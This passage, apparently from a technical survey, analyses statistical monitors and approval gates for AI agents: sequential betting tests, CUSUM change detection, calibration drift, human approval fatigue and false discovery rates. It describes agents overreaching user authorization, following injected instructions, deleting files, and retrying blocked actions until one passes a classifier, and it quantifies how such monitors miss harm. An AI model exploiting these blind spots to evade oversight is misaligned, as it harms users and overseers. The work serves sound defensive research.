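At each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence by 1.07 if any rule fires, much like a flag in the running example, and by 0.77 if none does, much like a pass. It halts the run once the evidence reaches 100, but it can't halt anything before step 50. If at least one rule fires at every step, the evidence reaches 100 at step 73.

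The multipliers are close to 1 because the rules also fire often in successful runs. In about 90% of the successful training runs, the share of steps with a rule firing never exceeded 68% from step 50 onwards. In about 40% of the failing ones, it never fell below 88%. The researchers set the bet to break even at the midpoint, 78%.

They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from real software projects, with a small coding agent that solved few of them. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. In the evaluation, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones. It saved 34% of the tokens, and the success rate among the runs that finished rose from 18% to 22%. Skipping a random third of the tasks would have saved about as many tokens but lost about a third of the successes, compared with 14% for the monitor.

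The false alarm rate is less certain. The monitor stopped 3 of 22 successful runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 35%. In training, it stopped only 1 of 34. The difference could be due to chance or to rules that fit the training runs too closely.

The 1% limit implied by a threshold of 100 covers only the luck of the bet. Chen and colleagues also allow for successful runs on which the rules fire unusually often, and for errors in learning the rules. With 34 successful training runs, their simplified formula gives a false alarm limit no lower than about 34% at 90% confidence, even if the learned rules were perfectly stable. An advantage of their proof over *E-valuator* is that the same runs can be used for both learning and calibration, but it requires that leaving out one training run rarely changes the monitor's behaviour much.

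Reviewers can also use the rules to see why the monitor was wrong. In one failing run, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file. In a successful run, the agent made some early errors and later fixed a file permission setting. At least one rule fired at every step of both runs, so their evidence rose identically and the monitor stopped both at step 73. A reviewer who looked at the file edits could have told the runs apart.

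### Is a single cut-off enough?

Schirmer and colleagues question whether a monitor needs a learned ratio. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed cut-off, which they choose using labelled runs. This method requires no classifiers, adds almost no computation, and doesn't need examples of runs of every length.

The argument for the learned ratio is that one score is a poor summary of a run. With a cut-off of 0.4, a run that scores 0.45 at every step never raises an alarm, while a run with a single dip to 0.35 does, even if its other scores are all excellent. A classifier can learn that the steady run is more worrying, and that a verifier tends to give lower scores at early steps, which a fixed cut-off ignores.

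Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same scores and labelled data. On MATH, they monitored one model that solved 90% of the problems and another that solved 26%. Under the stronger guarantee, the calibrated cut-off caught about as many wrong answers as the calibrated ratio and raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. With the 1/alpha threshold, the ratio exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on the weaker model.

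Two further tests used harmful text. In conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, the calibrated ratio caught more of the harmful ones than any other method. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained to spot harm as the text appeared, the cut-offs caught the most, nearly everything.

These results seem to contradict the HotpotQA table, in which a calibrated cut-off on the verifier's score caught less than half as many failing runs as the ratio. The quality of the verifier may explain the difference. A good verifier gives a clearly low score when something goes wrong, so one cut-off is enough. With a weak verifier, a monitor gains more by combining scores from several steps. The harmful-text results fit this explanation, but two datasets aren't enough to confirm it.

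The finding about earlier alarms may also be misleading, because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the runs that each method caught. If the ratio catches some difficult runs late and the cut-off misses them entirely, the ratio's average delay goes up even though it did better on those runs.

The comparison therefore supports starting with a calibrated cut-off and adding a learned ratio only if it catches more on the operator's own data. It also suggests that the choice of verifier matters more than the choice between these two methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced their verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, the share of wrong answers caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

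The cut-off also helps when missed failures are the main concern, because the operator can set it so that most failing runs raise an alarm before they end. The method in *E-valuator* can limit missed failures too if the operator swaps the hypotheses, although Schirmer and colleagues state that it can limit only false alarms. The swapped test clears good runs instead of raising alarms about bad ones, so it suits a gate better than a monitor. Either way, a strict limit on missed failures led to many false alarms in their tests, which is unavoidable when the verifier can't separate good runs from failing ones.

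### Approving single actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to a gate for an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores the action's risk between 0 and 1. The score depends on both the action and the screen, since the same payment page may offer "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". If the score is below the threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

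The researchers choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(harmful calibration actions that would go ahead + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget,

where n counts all the calibration actions. The extra 1 on top allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful and goes ahead.

This limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and executed, which is different from the false approval rate. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a gate with a budget of 5% could approve everything. To approve at most 1% of harmful actions, the operator would have to set the budget at 0.01%, which by the formula requires at least 9,999 calibration actions. About 100 of those would be harmful, so the method needs as many harmful examples as before.

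In a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% budget, the gate executed 90% of the actions. Harmful actions that went ahead made up 2.4% of the total, well within the budget. But that was 26 harmful actions, and the gate withheld only 108 actions in all. Even if all 108 were harmful, the gate would still have approved 19% of the harmful actions, far above the 1% limit in the running example.

In a related test that included the Diagnostician's decisions, the share of harmful executed actions rose to 5.7%, above the budget. The calibration covers only the Guardian's threshold, so nothing limits the harm from actions that the Diagnostician later releases. The operator would have to calibrate the two stages together or give each its own part of the budget.

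The gate rarely interrupts ordinary use. On 150 harmless tasks written for the study, it sent 0.4% of the steps to the Diagnostician. On 150 harmful tasks, it sent 19%, and 4.4% of all steps were harmful but still went ahead.

### Failure is easier to study than harm

*E-valuator* and *Learn then Bet* both test whether a run will fail at its task, and *E-valuator* mentions harmful runs only as a future application. Failures are convenient to study because they are common and easy to label. In the SWE-bench evaluation, 98 of 120 runs failed, and a program could have labelled each run using the tests that come with its task.

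Harm is rarer than task failure, and people may disagree about what counts as harm. It may also look quite different. Failing agents tend to repeat themselves and run into errors, and the seven learned rules detect those patterns. But an agent can submit a false police tip on its first attempt without any errors. The monitor's 30% catch rate on failing runs is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful actions it would catch.

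Gao reports one of the few tests on harmful behaviour by agents. The monitors tested are small classifiers called probes, some of which read a language model's internal activations. One test used AgentDojo, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry them out.

One probe scored a random harmful attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time, far better than the verifiers in *E-valuator*. Yet with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent did something harmful. A threshold that strict has to lie above nearly all the safe cases, so a probe with a good average ranking can still miss all the harm if a few safe cases score higher than the harmful ones.

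Other monitors in the test had the opposite problem and raised alarms on 19% to 20% of safe cases, even though their thresholds were set for 10%. The calibration set contained 100 independent safe cases, which is plenty for a 10% limit, but the test used different tasks. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases came from the same source, a monitor would do this badly by chance only about once in 600 tests.

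Another test, on agents using business software, had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. A 10% limit on false alarms needs 29 at the same confidence, so the method set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. A dashboard would have shown a false alarm rate of zero. Operators should check that a monitor can raise alarms before they treat a rate of zero as good news.

### When the calibration no longer applies

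All these guarantees depend on the assumption that a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability distribution. Several ordinary events can break this assumption.

The simplest case is a change of verifier. If the new version scores every step 0.1 lower, a cut-off of 0.4 now halts every run whose lowest score used to be below 0.5. A change of agent can be as harmful. A new model may write more confident explanations, and a verifier that gives higher scores to confident explanations will score its failing runs like the old model's successful ones. The operator needs fresh labelled runs after either change, even if the new version is better.

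The share of acceptable actions that the gate blocks also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a threshold blocks 2% of acceptable emails and 10% of acceptable code edits. If emails make up 80% of acceptable actions and code edits the rest, the gate blocks 3.6% of acceptable actions, within the 5% limit. If the agent's users switch to code edits and emails fall to 20%, the rate rises to 8.4%, even though the agent, the verifier and the threshold are the same. A separate threshold for each type of task would prevent this, but each would need its own 116 cases.

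A change in how common harmful actions are doesn't affect a limit on false blocks, but it does affect the budget in *CORA*, which limits the share of all actions that are harmful and executed. If harmful actions become twice as common and look the same as before, that share doubles.

Feng and colleagues try to correct for a changed mix of apps by weighting the calibration cases. If an app accounts for 10% of the calibration actions but 40% of the actions in use, each of its cases counts four times as much. They don't claim this restores the exact guarantee. Weighting can correct the proportions of known apps, but it can't help with an app that is missing from the calibration set, or with an update that changes how risky actions look in a known app.

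A monitor's own rejections can also make its calibration inaccurate. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for maintenance agents that examines engine data in successive windows. Rejected windows are left out of the history used to judge later ones, so one rejection can lead to a series of them. In one setting, thresholds calibrated on separate windows for a 5% limit rejected 9.8% of the windows from healthy engines. When the researchers calibrated on whole histories, including the monitor's own rejections, the average fell to between 2.1% and 3.4%. A monitor calibrated on smooth operation and used on engines that switched between operating conditions averaged 4.0%, but reached 6.1% in one repetition.

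Monitoring also makes it harder to collect new calibration data. When the monitor halts a run, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. If the operator recalibrates only on runs that finished, the data will lack the runs that had the most suspicious scores but would have succeeded, and the new threshold will be too strict. The operator can fix this by letting a random sample of runs continue despite an alarm. This carries little risk when the worst outcome is a wrong answer to a math problem. When the alarm concerns harm, the sample has to run in a sandbox, where the agent may behave differently.

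An operator can also test for drift directly by betting against the old rates on newly labelled cases. If checks have begun to flag 15% of acceptable actions instead of 10%, a bet on exactly that change needs about 250 labelled acceptable actions to grow to 20 times its starting stake. If checks now flag only 60% of harmful actions instead of 70%, the equivalent bet needs about 130 labelled harmful actions. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the operator would have to label about 13,000 actions to find that many, and until then the gate approves about three times as many harmful actions as intended.

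## How can a run that starts well and then goes wrong be halted?

The tests described so far assume that a run is either good or bad throughout. But an agent can work properly for 50 steps, then misread an error message and start deleting the wrong files. To show how this affects a test, we can treat the running example as one check per step, where the check flags a good step with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.7.

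Each good step lowers the total evidence S by 0.79 on average, so 50 good steps bring it to about −40. If the run then goes wrong, each bad step adds 1.03, so S takes about 38 bad steps to return to zero and about three more to reach the threshold of log 20. After 1,000 good steps, it would take more than 770. An agent with a longer good record can therefore do more damage before the monitor reacts. A gate with two thresholds would be even less suitable, because it would approve the run after about six steps and stop monitoring it.

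The problem is the alternative hypothesis, H1. The test compares "every step is good" with "every step is bad", and 50 good steps are overwhelming evidence against the second. The operator needs an H1 in which the steps are good before some unknown step ν, the change point, and bad from ν onward. Testing for this is called change detection.

### CUSUM

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

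W after this step = max(0, W before it + log-likelihood ratio of this step).

W starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that W equals the strongest evidence for a change across all possible change points, so resetting W to zero loses no useful evidence. If the evidence since step 20 favours "good", a change at step 20 is a worse explanation than no change, and the monitor can start again from the current step.

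With b = log 1,000, or 6.91, four flags in a row raise W from 0 to 7.78 and trigger an alarm. A single flag raises it to 1.95, and two passes bring it back to zero. If one pass interrupts the four flags, W reaches only 6.69, so it takes a fifth flag to trigger the alarm.

Page improved on Walter Shewhart's control charts, which test each measurement separately. In the example, Shewhart's method would halt the run at the first flag. On average, it would catch a bad run after 1.4 steps, but it would also halt a good run after ten.

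Engineers judge such a monitor by two averages. The average run length is the mean number of steps before a false alarm in a run that never goes wrong. The detection delay, as counted here, is the mean number of bad steps up to and including the one that triggers the alarm.

A threshold of log 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps. Each return to zero can be treated as the start of a new test. By Ville's inequality, a new test on a good run has at most one chance in 1,000 of reaching the threshold. On average, the monitor therefore goes through at least 1,000 tests before a false alarm, and each lasts at least one step. The true average in the example is higher, about 5,300 steps, mainly because of overshoot.

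The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per bad step, or 6.91/1.03 = 6.7 steps. An exact calculation gives 7.2 steps, compared with 41 for the test that started at step one. As with the gate, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2.2 steps.

### Two definitions of the best trade-off

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point, so theorists have to choose what to minimize. In 1971 Gary Lorden chose the worst case. If T is the step at which the monitor raises an alarm, his problem is to

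minimize the largest value, over every ν and every possible set of results before ν, of E[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | results before ν],

subject to E[T] ≥ γ if no change ever happens.

The ⁺ means negative values count as zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM with a threshold of log γ is asymptotically optimal, meaning its delay approaches the best possible as γ grows. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), this was the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal if its threshold makes the average run length equal γ.

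CUSUM's worst-case delay is easy to calculate. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) points out that W is never below zero when the change arrives, so the delay is longest when W is zero, as it is at the start of the run. The average delay is therefore at most 7.2 steps, whatever happened earlier, and it is shorter if a recent flag has left W above zero.

Albert Shiryaev's earlier formulation assumes that the operator knows how likely a change is. At each step, a run that is still good goes wrong with probability ρ. The problem is to

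minimize E[(T − ν)⁺] subject to P(T < ν) ≤ α,

where α is now the probability that the alarm comes before the change. The best rule updates the probability p that the run has already gone wrong, and raises an alarm when p is high enough. A threshold of 1 − α always satisfies the limit.

Suppose ρ is 1% and α is 5%. After a long series of passes, p settles at about 0.5%. Three flags in a row raise p to 86% and a fourth raises it to 98%, so the fourth flag triggers the alarm, as it does with CUSUM.

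Veeravalli and Banerjee derive Shiryaev's rule from a Bellman equation much like the one for a gate:

J(p) = min{λ(1 − p), p + E[J(p′)]}.

λ is the penalty for a false alarm, measured in undetected bad steps, and p′ is the probability after the next result. Another step adds a penalty of 0 if the run is still good and 1 if it has gone wrong. The rule has only one threshold because the monitor never accepts a run early.

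Lorden's version seems the safer starting point for agents. Shiryaev's model implies that every run goes wrong if it lasts long enough, and its α is reliable only if ρ is reliable. An operator who has just given an agent a new tool has little basis for choosing ρ.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

CUSUM needs both flag rates, and errors in the two have different effects. If checks flag bad steps less often than expected, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the delay can be much longer. If they flag only 30% of bad steps, W tends to fall and only an unusual series of flags can trigger the alarm. The alarm then takes more than 50 steps on average instead of seven. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of CUSUM with incorrect rates assume the evidence still rises after the change. It also finds a flaw in the proof of an earlier theorem that the delay is infinite when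 the evidence falls. The delay in the example is finite because the monitor keeps restarting until an unusual series of flags occurs.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a tuned rule can transfer badly to other models. The researchers developed a CUSUM rule on dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to two other models in dialogues where they introduced a decline on a fixed schedule. The rule detected the decline within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In dialogues without the researchers' controls, performance started to fall at the first turn, so there was no good period to use as a baseline.

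If checks flag good steps more often than expected, the false alarm guarantee fails. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods usually derive their thresholds from a known or simple distribution of the data before the change. This approach is impractical for the text that generative models receive and produce.

### E-detectors

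Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, remove the need to know that distribution. Their method builds on e-processes. At every step a new gambler arrives with one unit of money and bets that the run has just gone wrong. By step n, the gamblers have brought n units in total. If the run is still good, their bets are fair or unfavourable, so on average they can't hold more than they brought. An e-detector is any nonnegative measure M with this property, so that if there is no change,

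E[M at T] ≤ E[T] for every stopping time T.

If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, then M is at least 1,000 at that moment, so the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 steps.

The gamblers' total is easy to update. For the running example,

M after this step = (M before it + 1) × 7 for a flag, or × 1/3 for a pass.

The gamblers' total wealth is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Using only the richest gambler's wealth gives CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when both use a threshold of 1/alpha, because the total is never smaller and so never raises the alarm later.

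As in the earlier betting tests, the operator only needs to know that each good step has at most a 10% chance of a flag, given everything that came before. The moment of change may also depend on earlier results, for example when an agent goes wrong because of something it has just read. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a change as a shift in how the next output depends on the past, and notes that the shift may come from the tools or the retrieval system instead of the model.

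Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the point margins in games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average is at most −1 before the change. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 games (more than ten seasons) on average, the detector finds an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

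### Rare false alarms or probably none

A limit on how often false alarms occur is weaker than a limit on the chance of ever raising one. CUSUM will halt any good run that lasts long enough. The monitor in the example raises a false alarm every 5,300 steps on average, so it halts about 17% of good runs that last 1,000 steps and 85% of those that last 10,000. The ordinary test, started at step one, halts at most 5% of good runs, however long they last.

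The average run length also doesn't determine when false alarms occur. A monitor that halted half of all good runs at their first step and the other half at step 2,000 would have an average run length of about 1,000. CUSUM isn't that erratic, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out such behavior.

The operator can have the stronger limit and still catch late changes. A single gambler replaces the new gambler at every step. She divides one unit of money into shares, one for each possible change point, and starts betting each share at its own step. No money is added later, so Ville's inequality applies and the threshold is 20 for a 5% limit. Shin and colleagues note the drawback that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the change point, because infinitely many shares must add up to no more than one unit.

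Suppose the share for step n is 1/(n(n + 1)). The share for step 51 is then 1/2,652 and has to grow about 53,000-fold to reach 20. That takes about 11 bad steps. If runs can't exceed 100 steps, the gambler can use 100 equal shares, and each has to grow only 2,000-fold. The table gives the delays from Wald's approximation.

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay after 50 good steps | Delay after 1,000 good steps |
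|---|---|---|---|
| One test from step one | 5% of good runs | 41 | 772 |
| CUSUM, threshold log 1,000 | One per 1,000 steps on average | 7 | 7 |
| Equal shares, at most 100 steps | 5% of good runs | 7 | Not applicable |
| Shrinking shares, no step limit | 5% of good runs | 11 | 16 |

Many agents already have a step limit, and for them equal shares look like the best choice because the operator gets the 5% limit per run with almost no added delay. CUSUM makes more sense for an agent that runs for weeks, where an occasional false alarm is tolerable.

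### Testing a run against a model of expected behaviour

A monitor can use a model of how the system should behave instead of a verifier. The null hypothesis is that the model still holds, and three papers from 2026 present tests of this kind.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that gives a range of probabilities for each possible next state. The null hypothesis is that the true probabilities stay within those ranges after every history. The statistic is the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable under every set of probabilities in the ranges, and the monitor raises an alarm when that wealth reaches 1/alpha.

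In the running example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model allows a move to succeed 65% to 85% of the time, but an unmodelled wind raises this to 95% for moves to the right. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure is acceptable because the model puts its expected multiplier at no more than 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the agent always moves right, the natural logarithm of the stake grows by 0.045 per step on average, so a stake of 1 reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

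Kurečka and colleagues prove that, in the class of models they study, for every monitor that keeps its false alarm probability within alpha, there is a betting monitor that raises the alarm no later. How quickly a betting monitor detects a change depends on the information it uses to place its bets. For an agent that usually moves left, a monitor that learned separate probabilities for every cell took about 2,100 steps to detect the wind. A monitor that used the agent's coordinates, and so could learn that the wind was the same everywhere, took about 350. In tests on Markov chains and small grid worlds, Kurečka and colleagues' general-purpose monitor missed 5% of the mismatches that an ideal monitor caught, while two earlier designs missed 16% and 22%.

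In the second test, Cao and colleagues bet against a safety certificate, the learned risk function that should never rise on average. The function is at least 1 outside the safe region, so if it never rises on average (the null hypothesis), the probability of ever leaving that region is at most its starting value.

In a test on a robot arm with injected faults such as rotated commands, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention. Stopping it at the monitor's alarm reduced this to 19. The figure of 19 comes from a threshold that starts low and rises, which loosens the false alarm limit from 10% to about 27%, although no fault-free run triggered an alarm. With the ordinary threshold, the arm still left the workspace in 40 runs. Stopping the arm does not complete its task, and only about 6% of the faulty runs completed theirs with or without the stop.

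The third paper, *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), first tests whether agents in a repeated game are playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain on average by being the only one to switch actions. After each round, the monitor multiplies its evidence for each agent and each alternative action by 1 − λX, where X is the payoff the agent received minus the payoff the alternative would have given, and λ is the stake. It raises an alarm when any of these products reaches the total number of actions available across all agents, divided by alpha. With three agents, four actions each and an alpha of 5%, the threshold is 12/0.05 = 240.

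In games where the situation changes from round to round, checking for an equilibrium is computationally intractable. Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether each agent follows a specified policy, using the likelihood ratio of the agent's actions under a suspected alternative policy and the specified one. They prove that the average detection time is at most about the logarithm of the threshold divided by the KL divergence between the policies. In a simulated football game, detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to detect. The operator has to know either the policy or the payoffs of actions nobody took, and both are hard to know for an agent that works on the open web.

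All three tests start at step one, so they can have the same problem as the original test. Suppose the wind on the line rises only after 100 calm steps. The fixed bet loses 0.16 per calm step, and the gambler then needs about 350 windy steps to recover. She avoids this by not betting while nothing looks wrong. Cao and colleagues' rule stakes nothing while the recent changes in risk add up to a decrease. In a test where a disturbance began at step 100 of 400, this rule raised alarms more often than a valid certificate would allow from 82% of starting points. A rule that always bets did so from 18%. Gauthier and colleagues analyse only deviations that stay the same throughout, so their bounds don't cover an agent that changes its behaviour partway through. An operator could instead start a new copy of any of these tests at every step, as an e-detector does, and accept the weaker guarantee.

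### Harm before the alarm

None of these guarantees limits the damage an agent does before the alarm, which in the example comes after about seven bad steps. If each bad step has a one in ten chance of doing something nobody can undo, the chance of at least one such action by the seventh step is about 52%.

A better statistical test can't shorten the detection delay much. The lower bound on the delay is asymptotically the logarithm of the average run length before a false alarm, divided by the KL divergence. To detect failures sooner, the operator has to tolerate more false alarms or find a more informative check. Some failures are too fast for evidence to accumulate. In Cao and colleagues' tests, some faults pushed the robot arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough to raise an alarm.

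A system can sometimes undo the damage from a run that goes wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a CUSUM monitor for language model agents that learns only from healthy runs and takes about 200 microseconds per step. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint before the agent delivers an answer. This works for a draft or a file with a backup, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

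Irreversible actions therefore need a gate as well as a monitor. The operator has to recognize those actions in advance, and the false police tip showed how easy it is to miss one.

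## What do the guarantees promise over many actions?

A gate may test thousands of actions a day, but the limits of 5% and 1% in the running example apply to each action separately. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per run and completes 50 runs a day, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. If the gate's error rates equal the two limits, the operator can describe the same gate in four ways.

| What the promise covers | What it allows in the example |
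|---|---|
| Each action | A 5% chance of blocking an acceptable action and a 1% chance of approving a harmful one |
| A run of 200 acceptable actions | 10 false blocks on average |
| The deployment (10,000 actions a day) | About 500 false blocks a day, and one harmful action approved every ten days |
| The actions actually released | About one harmful action in every 95,000 |

If errors are independent, fewer than one run in 28,000 will finish without a false block. Overshoot lowers the gate's actual false block rate to 1.9%. At that rate, a run has about four false blocks on average, and only 2% of runs finish without one.

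The average number of false blocks doesn't depend on whether false alarms are independent, but the chance of having none does. If a monitor has n chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, Gao shows that the chance of at least one lies between p (when the false alarms always coincide) and np (when they never do). For ten chances at 5% each, it is between 5% and 50%, and it is 40% if they are independent.

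When harm is rare, the guarantee about released actions can require almost nothing of the gate, as with the budget in *CORA*. With the gate switched off, only 0.1% of released actions would be harmful, which is already well within a limit of 1%.

### Most blocked actions are acceptable

Of every 1,000 actions, 999 are acceptable, and the gate blocks about 50 of those acceptable actions. It blocks the one harmful action 99% of the time, so only about 2% of its blocks stop something harmful. With the gate's real error rates, that share is 5%. A likelihood ratio of 20 is strong evidence, but it raises a one-in-1,000 chance of harm to only 2%.

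A much lower false block rate helps, but most blocks can still stop harmless actions when harmful ones are rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands. The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one in six blocks would stop a harmful action.

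When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. It calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false block therefore typically leads to just one retry, but retries also give an agent more chances to carry out a harmful plan. If the classifier's misses were independent, an agent that made three harmful attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time.

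### What happens when people review the blocks

If a person reviews every block in the example, about 49 of every 50 actions they see are acceptable, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 98% of them. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

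Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

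Reviewers did better in a randomized experiment from outside the company, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve actions as the agent worked let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, so they caught about 60%. Both results are far below the 95% detection rate assumed for the human reviewer in the running example.

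If such reviewers can overturn any block and they approve 40% of the harmful actions they see, the overall false approval rate rises from 1% to 41%. If they perform like the paid testers, it rises to 87%. People may examine an action more carefully when they know a gate has blocked it, but they probably become less careful over time if 49 of every 50 warnings are wrong.

Reviewers also stop checking actions when they get tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the harm in 105 of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of approval prompts.

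Sending more actions to a person can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates 500. By the 300th routine prompt, the second guard's reviewer is approving out of habit and misses a malicious action. The example gate would produce a workload like the second guard's at its 5% limit.

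### Dividing an error budget over a run

The simplest remedy is to set a limit for the whole run and divide it among the actions. To keep the chance of any false block in 200 actions within 5%, the operator limits each action's chance to 0.025%. If each action's limit holds, this works however the errors depend on one another, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

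The blocking threshold rises from 20 to 4,000, so a block takes five straight flags instead of two. A harmful action needs about five more checks on average. If the number of actions is unknown, the operator can give action t 1/(t(t + 1)) of the budget, using the same shrinking shares as for late changes. Blocking the 1,000th action then takes nine straight flags.

Preventing nearly all false blocks is sensible if a false block ends the run and wastes hours of work. If a false block only forces a retry, this is unnecessary, and the operator may care more about whether most blocks are correct.

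### Limiting the share of blocks that are wrong

The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are wrong, which for a gate means blocks that stop acceptable actions. The share counts as zero if there are no blocks. A false discovery rate of 5% means that, on average, one block in 20 is a mistake. This differs from the false block rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the gate blocks.

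A gate has to decide about each action before it sees the next. For this online setting, Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose a method called e-LOND. It blocks action t if the action's e-value is at least 1/α_t, where

α_t = α × γ_t × (number of earlier blocks + 1).

α is the tolerated false discovery rate, and the γ_t are shares of the budget, fixed in advance, that add up to at most one. Each block makes later blocks easier because one mistake raises the fraction of blocks that are mistaken less when there are ten blocks than when there are two.

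This keeps the expected share of wrong blocks at or below α. A wrong block at action t adds 1 divided by the total number of blocks to that share. The total is at least the number of earlier blocks plus one, and a block requires an e-value of at least 1/α_t, so the addition is at most α × γ_t × the e-value. An acceptable action's e-value averages at most one, so the expected addition is at most α × γ_t. Over all actions, these bounds sum to at most α.

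The argument holds however the evidence about one action relates to the evidence about another. An earlier method, LOND, uses the same levels with p-values but requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent, a condition that *e-GAI* (2025) describes as rarely met in practice. LOND can be modified to allow any dependence, but the level at the 1,000th action then becomes about 7.5 times stricter. With e-LOND, the levels don't have to be made stricter.

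Suppose the operator wants at most 10% of blocks to be wrong over 1,000 actions and splits the error allowance equally among the actions. The first block then needs a likelihood ratio of 10,000, or five straight flags. After nine blocks, the next one needs a ratio of only 1,000, or four straight flags. Thresholds this high make sense when harm is rare, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a ratio of 10,000 raises the probability of harm to about 91%.

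The extra checks add little to the total because harmful actions are rare. A harmful action needs about six more checks on average, but an acceptable action needs only about 0.2 more, because few acceptable actions come close to a block. The gate would then interrupt reviewers far less often, provided the fifth flag is as informative as the first.

If no actions are harmful, every block is wrong, so the method has to keep the chance of any block within 10%. But it limits only the average share of wrong blocks, so on a day with three blocks, all three could still be mistakes. It also doesn't limit false approvals, so the gate still needs its lower threshold.

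An auditor who examines a whole day's log at once can use a batch method from *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020), which also allows any dependence between the e-values. With 1,000 actions and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the auditor can flag ten actions if each has an e-value of at least 1,000. The online gate would have required an e-value of at least 10,000 to flag the first of them.

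### Averaging or multiplying evidence

Sometimes the operator wants a single verdict on a whole run. The null hypothesis is then that every action in the run is acceptable, and the operator has to combine the actions' e-values.

E-values can be averaged however they depend on each other, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. Multiplying them requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most one given everything that came before it, which is the same fairness condition that Ville's inequality requires.

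Averaging the e-values suits a run with one terrible action, while multiplying them suits a run in which many actions are slightly suspicious. If 199 actions have e-values of 1/100 and one has 10,000, the average is about 50, enough to halt the run at a threshold of 20, but the product is practically zero. If ten actions each have an e-value of 2, the average is only 2, but the product is 1,024.

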